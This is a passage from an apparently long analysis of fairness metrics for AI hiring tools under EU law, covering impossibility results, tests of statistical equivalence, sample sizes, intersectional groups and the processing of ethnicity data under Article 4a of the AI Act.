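FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova published this identity, writing TPR as one minus the false negative rate. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ.

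Suppose the provider wants to raise the precision for women to 88.9% and keep their true positive rate at 80%. The identity gives a false positive rate of 0.4/0.6 × 1/8 × 0.8, or 6.7%, so the tool must select 16 unqualified women instead of 24. It then passes predictive parity but fails equalised odds, because an unqualified man still has a 10% chance of being selected. The selection rate for women also drops from 38% to 36%, further below the men's 45%.

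The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the tool selects no unqualified people from either group, since precision is then 100% and both false positive rates are zero. (A tool that selected no qualified people would escape as well, but nobody would buy it.)

Chouldechova investigated a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been classed as high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its program satisfied predictive parity, meaning that its precision was equal for both groups. Chouldechova analysed data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both findings. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and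 39% of white defendants had reoffended, so a program with equal precision could not also have had equal error rates.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

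The CV example shows why. Let *a* be the average score of qualified applicants and *b* that of unqualified applicants, with both averages the same for men and women. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* = 0.5 for men and 0.4*a* + 0.6*b* = 0.4 for women. The only solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Every qualified applicant would have to score 1 and every unqualified applicant 0, which no real hiring tool will achieve.

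Allowing small differences does not remove the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The results hold however the scores are produced, so a human recruiter who rates applicants faces the same conflict. How much it matters depends on the size of the differences and the consequences of errors. The CV tool's precision differs by 4.7 percentage points, which an employer might accept, while the errors in COMPAS affected people's liberty.

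### Why demographic parity and equal error rates conflict

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, analyse a conflict that matters more for hiring. A group's selection rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR. If the true and false positive rates are the same for men and women, the difference between their selection rates is:

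(*p* of men − *p* of women) × (TPR − FPR)

For the CV tool this is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, which matches the gap of 7 percentage points. The gap closes if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the second case, a qualified applicant has no better chance of being selected than an unqualified one.

The formula also means that improving the tool would widen the gap. A perfect tool would select all 300 qualified men and all 160 qualified women, which is 50% of all the men and 40% of all the women. It would pass every metric in the table except demographic parity, on which it would do worse than the present tool.

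To reach parity at 45%, the provider has to select 28 more women. The tool then fails equalised odds whether the provider picks only qualified women or draws at random from the women the tool rejected. In the first case, the true positive rate for women rises to 97.5%, and a qualified man has a noticeably lower chance of being selected than a qualified woman. In the second, about 24 of the 28 will be unqualified, and the false positive rate for women will roughly double to 20%.

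The conflict grows with the difference in base rates between groups. Bargh and colleagues give an invented mortgage example in which a third of older applicants and a tenth of younger ones repay on time. A program preselects 30% of each group, including 70% of the reliable payers in each. Among applicants who will not repay on time, it preselects 10% of the older ones and 26% of the younger ones.

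Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, apply this argument to existing practice. In its framework for assessing risk profiling, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends comparing selection rates but does not explicitly mention error rates. An authority that follows the framework could find equal selection rates and miss a large difference in how often each group is wrongly suspected, or find unequal rates in a system that makes mistakes equally often for every group. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking the base rates before relying on parity. This is sensible advice, but authorities often lack the information about correct answers that they need to follow it.

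### Which metric fits EU law?

The most influential proposal comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*. They call the comparison of proportions in *Seymour-Smith* the Court of Justice's "gold standard" but note that the Court has often departed from it. In *Gerster*, for example, the Court looked only at the disadvantaged group. These were part-time workers in the Bavarian civil service, 87% of whom were women.

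Wachter and colleagues find two statistical tests in the case law. Under the first, there is demographic disparity if the protected group makes up a larger share of the people who lose out than of the people who benefit. The second, which they call negative dominance, requires the group to make up more than half of those who lose out and less than half of those who benefit. Women make up 42.9% of the applicants whom the CV tool rejects and 36.0% of those it selects, so the first test detects a disparity and the second does not.

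They reject negative dominance because it gives small minorities the least protection. In their example, a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees makes a decision that harms all 10 Black employees. If the decision also harms just 10 of the 100 white employees, Black employees are no longer a majority of those harmed. The test worked tolerably in early sex discrimination cases because women were about half the population.

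Wachter and colleagues recommend conditional demographic disparity, a refinement of the first test that builds on earlier work by Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders. It compares *D* and *A* among people who share a relevant attribute, such as the same school grades. They illustrate it with a study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most people, and it disappeared within departments. One department in their table admitted 82% of women and 62% of men.

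The result depends on which attribute the tester chooses. Suppose that 100 of the 600 men and 160 of the 400 women in the CV test have had a career break, and that the tool selects 50% of applicants without a break and 20% of those with one. It then selects 270 men and 152 women, as in the table. The tool selects men and women at the same rate among applicants with a break and among those without one, so conditional demographic disparity is zero. Yet the penalty for career breaks may itself be indirect discrimination. Wachter and colleagues accept that judges should make such choices. They propose the metric as standard evidence for courts, with no pass mark, so that developers do not settle legal questions in code.

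*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, a later article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, divides metrics into two kinds. A system that reproduces the decisions in its data without error automatically satisfies a "bias preserving" metric, such as equalised odds. The perfect CV tool therefore satisfies equalised odds, even though it selects 50% of the men and only 40% of the women. "Bias transforming" metrics, such as demographic parity, do not take the existing distribution as given.

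Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims to remove the effects of past disadvantage (substantive equality) as well as to treat like cases alike (formal equality). They therefore recommend bias-transforming metrics. They add that a company relying on a bias-preserving metric may have to justify the resulting differences in court.

The rules on indirect discrimination, which apply to neutral practices with unequal effects, support their reading of the law's aims. That reading is less persuasive as a rule for design. A provider that adjusts scores by sex to reach parity may breach the limits on positive action set in *Kalanke*. Bargh and colleagues show that parity can also hide unequal errors. Parity would forbid gaps that a court would find justified.

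Others doubt that any metric can represent the law. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers under a demographic parity constraint on three standard data sets, including COMPAS, and also measured conditional demographic disparity in the results. The constraint performed differently on each data set, and they concluded that whether the outcome is legally fair depends on the case and its justification. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a study of monitoring in hiring, takes a similar view but still describes metrics as valuable for identifying risks, particularly if they cover several characteristics and recruitment stages.

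Separating the steps of a discrimination case can resolve much of this disagreement. Selection rates are closest to what the Court compared in *Seymour-Smith*, and a rejected woman could use the CV tool's rates of 45% and 38% to help establish a presumption of indirect discrimination. Error rates and conditional comparisons become relevant when the employer tries to justify the gap. The employer could show that qualified women had the same 80% chance of selection as qualified men. The court would then have to examine whether "qualified" measured something the job needed, along with the rest of the justification. On this reading, a provider that reports only demographic parity or only equalised odds gives its customers half the evidence they may need. Anyone could calculate both measures from the eight counts in the first table.

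### What the choice assumes about why groups differ

Meding notes that fairness metrics contain moral norms. These norms are mainly about how to treat a difference in base rates. In the CV test, 50% of men and 40% of women are qualified. This difference has at least three possible explanations, and each supports using a different metric.

The difference may simply reflect who happened to apply, for example if the advertisement reached many women from outside the profession. Equalised odds then seems reasonable, because the tool treats equally qualified people alike and women as a group have suffered no wrong that the employer should correct. Demographic parity would require the tool to favour some applicants for no good reason.

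The difference may be real but result from earlier unfairness, for example if employers gave men the assignments that count as experience. The tool would still satisfy equalised odds, and it would carry the old disadvantage into the next job. Demographic parity would prevent this, but the employer would select some people who are less prepared, unless it also trained them. Whether an employer should accept that burden for a wrong it did not commit is a political question.

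Finally, women may be just as qualified as men, but the people who labelled the data may have underrated them. The true positive rate of 80% for women would then be unreliable, because it leaves out qualified women who were labelled unqualified. Selection rates do not depend on the labels, so demographic parity is the safer measure here.

Testing the tool cannot distinguish between these three explanations, because each can produce the same eight counts. The provider needs other evidence, such as how the employer advertised the job, how people with different CVs later performed, and who decided what "qualified" means. If it chooses equalised odds without such evidence, it is assuming that the 10-point difference in qualifications is both real and not its responsibility. Bargh and colleagues mention removing the causes of unequal base rates in society as one strategy, but no provider can do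 this. They note that where base rates stay unequal, only random selection satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds.

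## How large a difference is acceptable and how it is shown

Few tools produce exactly equal results for two groups, so a provider needs to set a tolerance, the largest difference it will accept, before testing. It also has to allow for chance. The CV-screening tool selected 80% of the qualified applicants in both groups, but a different set of applicants would have given slightly different figures, and equal rates are weaker evidence when fewer people are tested.

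### Who sets the tolerance

For now, the provider does, since neither the Act nor the courts supply a number. Mittelstadt expects little help from harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance. Industry dominates the bodies that write them, and critics question whether such bodies should settle moral issues. When these bodies have had to write about such issues, as in a standard on social responsibility, they have followed whatever agreement already existed in law and policy. He therefore predicts that the standards will describe how to measure a gap and leave the provider to judge it. (The draft standard on bias does have a rule on tolerances, which the section on technical standards covers.)

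Researchers who turn the Act into checklists also don't specify an acceptable difference. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists checks for each of the Act's main requirements. For fairness in algorithms, the check is whether the provider has applied fairness metrics across protected groups, so a provider could pass with a gap of any size.

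A single tolerance for all systems would make little sense. If the true positive rate may differ by 5 percentage points between groups, the CV tool could select 80% of qualified men and 75% of qualified women. Among 10,000 qualified women, that means 500 fewer interviews than at the men's rate. The same tolerance would be far too large for a fraud detector that wrongly accuses 2% of one group, because it could then wrongly accuse 7% of another.

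A ratio can make a small difference look large. A rate of 0.2% is twice a rate of 0.1%, but the difference affects only one person in a thousand. In the test of car insurance prices in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026), a company passes only if the gap between groups is small both in dollars and as a ratio. The dollar limit, 5% of the average price, comes from a draft Colorado rule, and the ratio limit, 0.80, comes from American hiring practice.

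### The four-fifths rule

The 0.80 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal bodies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, American agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group. Developers like the rule because it is simple and requires only selection rates. The CV tool passes with a ratio of 0.84.

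The four-fifths rule has no legal status in EU law. Mittelstadt notes that most research on AI fairness builds on American discrimination law, whose concepts do not fully correspond to European ones. In *Seymour-Smith*, the House of Lords found the difference considerable even though the ratio was 0.89, well above four-fifths.

Even in the United States, the four-fifths rule was only a rule of thumb. The Guidelines allow agencies to act on smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant, and to disregard larger ones that rest on small numbers. People who apply the rule elsewhere tend to drop these qualifications, and some change the rule itself. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a maximum difference of 0.2 between selection rates. A tool that selects 10% of men and 5% of women would easily pass that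 version, with a difference of 0.05, although the ratio of its selection rates is 0.5, well below four-fifths.

The American government is abandoning the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal personnel office then removed references to them from its own regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its interpretive part of the Guidelines in November, but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses that rescission would leave in force the statutory ban on unjustified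 disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. A European provider that cites the four-fifths rule is therefore relying on a foreign guideline that the American government no longer supports.

### Why finding no difference proves little

The usual statistical test assumes that both groups have the same rate. The tester then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, the gap is called "statistically significant". Many auditors pass a system unless they find a significant gap.

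Under this rule, a provider is more likely to pass if it tests fewer people, which also costs less. Suppose the CV tool would in the long run select 80% of qualified men but only 70% of qualified women. A test on 300 qualified men and 160 qualified women would miss this gap about one time in three. With 30 qualified men and 16 qualified women, it would miss the gap about nine times in ten.

In a very large test, such as one with 50,000 qualified people in each group, a gap of one percentage point would almost always be statistically significant, though few people would think it worth correcting. Huang and Hooker conclude that a significance test cannot provide positive evidence of fairness.

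Ferrara and colleagues nevertheless prefer significance tests to fixed thresholds, because a fixed threshold does not adjust for the size of a group. They trained models on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data and compared selection rates between groups. For one small group, a fixed threshold of 10 points signalled unfairness in roughly half of the splits, while their own test found no significant violation in any split. For a large group in a data set on incomes, their test also detected a gap that was below the threshold. Their method prevents false alarms based on a handful of cases, but it may have found no significant violation for the small COMPAS group only because there were too few people to detect one.

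*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) describes a test that assumes the gap is within the tolerance and declares a violation only if the data show that it is larger. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a version for gaps in either direction. With such a test, a system no longer fails over a trivial gap just because the sample is large, but a small sample still makes it easier for a system with too large a gap to pass. Tang and colleagues also offer a more sensitive procedure for early warnings, which misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms.

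### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption by treating the gap as too large until there is evidence that it isn't. Donald Schuirmann described the standard procedure in 1987 for drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to show that two versions of a medicine work alike, and failing to find a difference is not enough. Huang and Hooker argue that a fairness audit should put the same burden of proof on the company.

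For the CV tool, let the tolerance be 5 percentage points on the true positive rate. The observed difference is zero. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one sample to the next, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2/300 + 0.8 × 0.2/160) = 0.039

Multiplying the standard error by 1.645 gives a 90% confidence interval of about ±6.4 percentage points. The tool passes only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5, so it fails. The data are compatible with a tool that treats both groups equally, but also with one whose selection rate for qualified women is 6 points lower.

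The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because the test checks two limits, one for each direction, each with a 5% risk of error. The true gap cannot lie beyond both limits at once, so the risk of wrongly passing the tool stays at 5%.

| Test | Starting assumption | The system passes if | CV tool, true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance test | There is no gap | The data do not show a gap | Passes |
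| Test for excess over the tolerance | The gap is within the tolerance | The data do not show a larger gap | Passes |
| Equivalence test | The gap is at or beyond the tolerance | The data show a smaller gap | Does not pass |

Huang and Hooker propose three verdicts for a bias test: pass if the interval lies entirely within the tolerance, fail if it lies entirely outside, and "insufficient information" if it crosses the limit. The CV tool gets the third verdict, so the provider should collect more data or follow another procedure it set in advance.

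The tool's selection rates, 45% and 38%, give different results under three tests. The gap between them is statistically significant, so the tool fails a significance test for demographic parity. Their ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. The 90% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.74 to 0.96, so an equivalence test with a limit of 0.80 is again inconclusive. A report that states only one of these results could mislead an authority even if it were accurate.

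The appropriate test depends on who has to prove what. A provider must demonstrate that its system meets the Act's requirements, and an equivalence test fits that duty best. An authority that wants to fine the provider for exceeding a tolerance needs evidence that the provider exceeded it, so the approach of Tang and colleagues suits the authority better. The Act prescribes neither test, and its phrase "probabilistic thresholds" could cover both.

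### How many people a test needs

The provider can work out the size of an equivalence test before collecting any data. If the true rates are equal, the number of qualified people it needs in each group is roughly:

*n* = 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / *d*²

*p* is the true positive rate and *d* is the tolerance. The value 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly passing a tool at 5%, and 1.282 gives a fair tool an 80% chance of passing. With *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.05, *n* is about 1,100 qualified applicants in each group. Since half of the men and 40% of the women are qualified, the provider would need about 2,200 men and 2,750 women, nearly five times as many applicants as it tested.

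Halving the tolerance quadruples the sample needed. At 10 points, about 275 qualified people per group would be enough, and the existing results would already pass. At 3 points, the provider would need more than 3,000 per group. A provider that sees its results before setting the tolerance will be tempted to choose 10 points, which is a good reason to insist on a dated record of the tolerance.

A small real gap also increases the number of people needed for the test. If the tool selects 80% of qualified men and 78% of qualified women, the 2-point gap is well within a 5-point tolerance, but the provider would need about 2,300 qualified people per group to have the same chance of showing that.

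Huang and Hooker's general formula gives only about 790 people per group for the CV tool when the groups have equal rates. The formula accounts for one limit, but an equivalence test must show that the difference is within both, and with 790 people per group a fair tool would pass only about 60% of the time. That sample size is right for a provider that needs to show only that women are not more than 5 points worse off. Discrimination law also protects men, so the two-sided test is safer.

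These calculations need a correct standard error, and in audits that use regression to adjust for legitimate differences between people, the standard error is often wrong. Huang and Hooker point out that the usual formulas treat leftover variation as random, whereas pricing software normally gives the same customer the same price every time. When they reanalysed published quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, the usual standard errors were wrong by a factor of up to 2.6. The standard method for finding proxies flagged none of the insurers, and their corrected method flagged 16. The data described postcode areas rather than individual customers, so they present the result as an illustration, not as a finding about any company. The comparison of two rates for the CV tool avoids this problem because its uncertainty comes from which applicants happened to be in the test.

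### Combined groups

Groups become much smaller when a provider combines characteristics to form what researchers call intersectional groups. If 16 of the 160 qualified women belong to an ethnic minority and the tool selects 13 of them, the 95% interval for their selection rate runs from 57% to 93%. This is the Wilson interval, which is more reliable than the simple formula for a group this small. Each woman accounts for 6.25 points of the rate, so a single decision changes it by more than the tolerance.

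Sorting applicants by two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability gives 80 combinations, with an average of fewer than six qualified people in each. *meval* (2025), which presents a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, notes that small groups make measuring uncertainty properly both more important and more difficult.

Some groups are too small for a significance test to detect unfairness, whatever the result. Ferrara and colleagues calculated these minimum sizes, or "resolution limits", for their test. If a system rejects 90% of all applicants, which is common in hiring, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can detect a disadvantage. If 30 minority women applied and the system rejected all of them, the test would still find no violation.

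Merging small groups into a larger one gives narrower intervals but can hide differences between them. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025), a study of physics students in introductory courses, compared a single "Asian" category with 19 subgroups. After the course, the average scores of 15 subgroups very probably differed from the broad category's average. The researchers recorded the broad category before 2022 and the subgroups afterwards, so some of the difference may reflect changes over time.

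Splitting people into smaller groups can also hide a disparity. Mittelstadt warns of a "divide and conquer" approach. A provider could divide women into so many small groups that none has a significant gap, even if women as a whole are clearly worse off. The provider should therefore report results for the broad groups as well as the combined ones, and explain why it defined the groups as it did.

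### Testing many groups at once

Testing each additional group adds another chance of a false alarm. If a provider runs 20 independent significance tests at the 5% level on a perfectly fair tool, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group needs a result below 0.25%. This prevents most false alarms but also misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The tester ranks the results from the smallest probability to the largest and compares the first with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75% and so on. The tester flags every group up to the last one below its limit. If the three smallest values are 0.1%, 0.4% and 3%, and none of the others meets its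 limit, the procedure flags two groups, while Bonferroni would flag one. Tang and colleagues combine the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with their test for excess over the tolerance, and prove that the combination works in large samples when the groups do not overlap.

Both corrections make it harder to flag any particular group. If a system passes unless a gap is found, a provider can therefore make a bad result less likely to be flagged by adding more groups to the test.

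If a tool must pass an equivalence test for every group, the provider doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. A tool with an unacceptable gap for any group has at most a 5% chance of passing, because it would have to pass the test for that group. But a fair tool will often fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing for each of 20 independent groups, its chance of passing for all of them is about 1%. Few providers would accept such a test, so a sensible design would require equivalence for a short list of main groups and check the others for warning signs.

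### Pooling information across groups

Statisticians can learn more about a small group by also using data from the other groups. Medical researchers have the same problem with small groups when they check whether a drug works equally well for different kinds of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) describes such checks across 10 to 30 subgroups. Separate estimates for each subgroup are imprecise, and readers tend to make too much of the extreme ones. The paper cites evidence from repeated trials of the same design that estimates pooled across subgroups can predict results better than separate ones.

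*MESD* (2026), a paper on whether AI explanations are equally stable for different groups, uses a formula that shows how pooling works:

pooled estimate = *w* × group's own result + (1 − *w*) × overall average, where *w* = *n*/(*n* + λ)

The larger the group (*n*), the more weight its own result gets. The value λ determines how strongly the formula pulls small groups' results towards the average.

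Suppose the CV tool selects only 10 of the 16 qualified minority women, or 62.5%, while the average for all qualified applicants is 80%. With λ = 16, the group's own result gets half the weight and the pooled estimate is 71%. With λ = 64, it gets a fifth of the weight and the estimate is 76.5%. The first estimate is 9 points below the average, which is outside the tolerance, and the second is 3.5 points below, which is within it. The same 16 decisions can therefore look acceptable or unacceptable depending on λ.

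A multilevel model, the more general form of this method, estimates the strength of the pull from the data and pulls the groups less if they differ widely. It can also include separate effects for sex, ethnicity and age, so that the estimate for minority women draws on data on women and on minorities. The model then assumes that any additional effect of the combination is probably small unless the data are strong enough to show otherwise. In the physics study, the separate effects accounted for about 82% of the variation between groups.

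That assumption may be reasonable for exam scores, but it can hide discrimination. If a tool penalises something that appears only in the CVs of minority women, their result really does differ from those of other groups, and pooling will understate the difference. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding which groups to investigate first. A provider that reports them should also give the raw counts and the model's assumptions, so that an authority can see how much of the result comes from the data on the 16 women.

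### Is strict proof too much to ask?

Providers can reasonably object that many of them cannot prove equivalence. To find 1,100 qualified minority women at the rates in the CV example, a provider would need about 27,500 female applicants, and a start-up may never have that many. If the law required such proof, either only large companies could sell hiring tools, or providers would set tolerances so wide that passing would not be evidence of fairness.

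A provider can partly make up for the shortage of data on small groups, because a test set does not have to resemble the applicant pool. The provider can deliberately include more people from those groups and combine records from several customers. This costs money, because someone has to judge whether each additional person is qualified, and the provider needs to know who belongs to which group. But it requires far fewer CVs than a test set that includes minority women in their usual proportion.

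A provider that still falls short can report a wider margin that its data do support. The CV tool's data show equivalence within 7 points but not within 5. That is more informative than "no significant difference", and an authority can decide whether 7 points is acceptable for that use.

A company's small size is a weaker excuse, because a qualified woman who is denied an interview loses just as much when a small firm built the tool. The Act lets smaller companies simplify their documentation but does not exempt them from testing.

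These methods may not be enough for the 16 minority women, and the result could remain "insufficient information" for years. The provider can still publish the counts, examine the individual rejections and add cases as the tool is used. An authority might accept this result from a provider that had looked for more data. It would have less reason to accept it for women as a whole, because another 4,000 CVs would probably be enough to reach a conclusion.

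## Data on ethnicity, disability and other protected characteristics

Providers must look for ethnic bias in their tools, which requires knowing who belongs to which ethnic group. Employers seldom record this, and Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits anyone from processing such data unless an exception applies.

*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains that the restriction covers only some of the characteristics that discrimination law protects. EU directives protect six: sex, age, disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. The last four are also special category data under the GDPR. Sex and age are not, so a provider can compare men with women, or older with younger applicants, under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

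Even if ethnicity is deleted from the data, a tool can still rely on a proxy such as a postcode, and the provider must know people's ethnicity to find out whether it does. Before the AI Act, explicit consent was the only exception to the GDPR's ban on using such data that sometimes suited bias tests. The GDPR also allows exceptions in EU or national law for reasons of substantial public interest, but van Bekkum knew of no national law that made one for bias testing. Article 4a of the AI Act now makes one.

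### The conditions in Article 4a

Article 4a(1) lets providers of high-risk systems "exceptionally" process special category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Court of Justice applies a demanding test of strict necessity in data protection cases. Van Bekkum infers from this test that a provider must define which bias it is looking for, choose the least intrusive method that works, and use a sample if a sample is enough. But an equivalence test with a 5-point tolerance needs about 1,100 qualified people per group, so a provider that records the ethnicity of only 50 intrudes on their privacy and learns very little. A sample-size calculation made in advance would be good evidence of necessity.

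Six further conditions apply:

- **(a) No adequate substitute.** The provider must be unable to do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The word "effectively" means that it need not accept a substitute that gives wrong answers.
- **(b) Technical protection.** The provider must limit re-use of the data and apply state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
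- **(c) Controlled access.** Only authorised people bound by confidentiality may see the data, and the provider must document their access. Recruiters who use the CV tool should never see an applicant's ethnicity.
- **(d) No transfer.** Other parties may not receive the data or have access to them.
- **(e) Deletion.** The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
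- **(f) Recorded reasons.** The provider's GDPR records must explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

Deletion makes it harder to check a test later, because the individual records may be gone when an authority questions the result. The provider can keep the counts of selected and rejected people in each group, as long as no group is so small that someone could recognise its members. But nobody can later split those counts by age or sex if the provider did not do so before deleting the records.

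The provider also needs one of the GDPR's general legal grounds for processing personal data. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible ground, since Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for bias. That obligation applies to Annex III systems only from December 2027, so a provider that tests earlier may need another ground.

Van Bekkum reads the exception as limited to bias in the training, validation and testing data, because it refers to Article 10(2)(f) and (g). On this reading, a provider could count the minority applicants in its data but not use their ethnicity to look for bias in the model. This follows the wording closely but would defeat much of the exception's purpose, since examining the data often means testing the system's outputs. A cautious provider would explain in its records why its output tests are part of examining the data.

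### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 4a(2) extends the old exception in Article 10(5) to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in recital 9 that deployers can cause bias too, and that bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk list, such as software that scores applications for public permits or licences. The European Commission told national delegations in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026) that police forces can also rely on the exception.

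| | Article 10(5), 2024 | Commission proposal, 2025 | Article 4a, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Providers | Providers and deployers | Providers and deployers |
| For which systems | High-risk | All AI systems and models | All AI systems and models |
| Standard for high-risk providers | Strictly necessary | Necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Standard for everyone else | No exception | Necessary and proportionate | Strictly necessary |

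Article 4a(2) expressly "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. An employer that suspects that its CV tool is rejecting minority applicants may check, but does not have to under this article. The employer therefore cannot rely on Article 4a(2) as a legal obligation that justifies processing the data under the GDPR. A private employer would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests instead. People can object to processing on that ground, and van Bekkum warns that the data may become unrepresentative if many do.

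### Arguments for and against widening the exception

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions, gave the change qualified support in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They accepted that undetected bias may harm more people than the processing does, and that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. But they wanted to limit the exception for other systems to cases where the risk is serious enough, and to restore the strict necessity standard that the Commission had proposed to drop.

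Parliament and Council both backed the new legal basis but still had to agree on its safeguards, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The final text restores the strict necessity requirement and limits the exception to the harmful kinds of bias named in Article 10. It does not set a separate threshold for how serious the risk must be.

For companies, the clearest argument in favour is the case of Breeze, a Dutch dating app. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told the company that it could, and had to, adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not high-risk, so Article 10(5) did not let Breeze use ethnicity data for this.

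An early 2024 article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarises the arguments against any such exception: storing data on ethnicity or religion itself threatens privacy and can lead to further stigma, thieves may steal the data, companies may abuse the exception, and having the data does not guarantee that engineers can remove the bias. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), researchers working with the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, argue in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that uncertainty about how the AI Act and the GDPR interact makes it important to develop bias tests that need no such data.

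The privacy risks are much the same whether or not a system is on the high-risk list, so they are a better argument for strict safeguards than for excluding Breeze. The larger weakness of the new exception is that companies don't have to use it. A company that measures a gap between ethnic groups creates evidence that a claimant may later use, so companies that expect a bad result have the least reason to measure.

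### Does the ban on transfer hinder outside auditors?

Read literally, condition (d) prevents a provider from giving an outside auditor the ethnicity records it holds under Article 4a, or from letting the auditor view them on the provider's computers. The provider could argue that an auditor under contract acts on its behalf, as a GDPR "processor". The GDPR does not count processors as "third parties", but Article 4a refers to "other parties", and it is unclear whether the two terms mean the same thing.

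An auditor can still write the test, have the provider run it and examine the counts, but must trust that the provider used the right records. The auditor can also recruit volunteers, or use figures from a body that already holds the data lawfully. Van Bekkum thinks that providers, too, may still receive anonymised data from such bodies, including statistics offices. The ban therefore makes independent audits for ethnic bias harder and less reliable, but not impossible. It does not affect audits for bias by sex or age.

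The ban also makes the problem of small groups harder to solve. Employers that collect ethnicity data under Article 4a cannot send the records to the CV tool's provider to create a larger test set. Each employer could instead send counts for the provider to add up.

### Asking volunteers

Consent is valid only if people give it freely. Job applicants may fear that refusing will harm their application, so an employer cannot safely rely on their consent. Applicants who agree may also differ from those who refuse.

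Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants in the CV test belong to an ethnic minority, and the tool selects 26 of them. It selects 396 of the other 900, or 44%. The employer asks about ethnicity after announcing the results, and 20 of the selected minority applicants answer, along with 20 of the 74 rejected ones. The selection rate among the minority applicants who answered is 50%, but the true rate is 26%. Asking before the decision avoids this error but puts more pressure on applicants.

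A provider can instead pay people who are not applying for a job to supply their CVs and state their ethnicity. These people have less reason than applicants to feel pressured, but the provider has to show that they resemble real applicants. It also has to decide how to define ethnic groups. The Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finance* (2017) that no single criterion determines ethnic origin, and van Bekkum found no established practice on whether people should classify themselves.

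Volunteers may be the only practical source of data on disability, since a name or postcode gives little indication of it. The provider should ask about the kind of disability, because a tool that works badly for blind applicants may show no gap for disabled people as a whole.

### Inferring ethnicity from names and postcodes

A provider can also use software to infer ethnicity from a surname or an address, but the GDPR's restriction on special category data may still apply. In a 2022 case on Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests (C-184/20), the Court of Justice held that data indirectly revealing a person's sexual orientation are special category data. A provider that infers ethnicity to compare ethnic groups should therefore expect the same rules to apply.

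The guesses are also often wrong. Suppose the software recognises 50 of the 100 minority applicants and wrongly labels 100 of the other 900 as minority. It is right about 85% of all applicants. If its mistakes have nothing to do with whom the CV tool selects, the results are as follows:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual minority | 100 | 26 | 26% |
| Actual majority | 900 | 396 | 44% |
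| Labelled minority | 150 | 57 | 38% |
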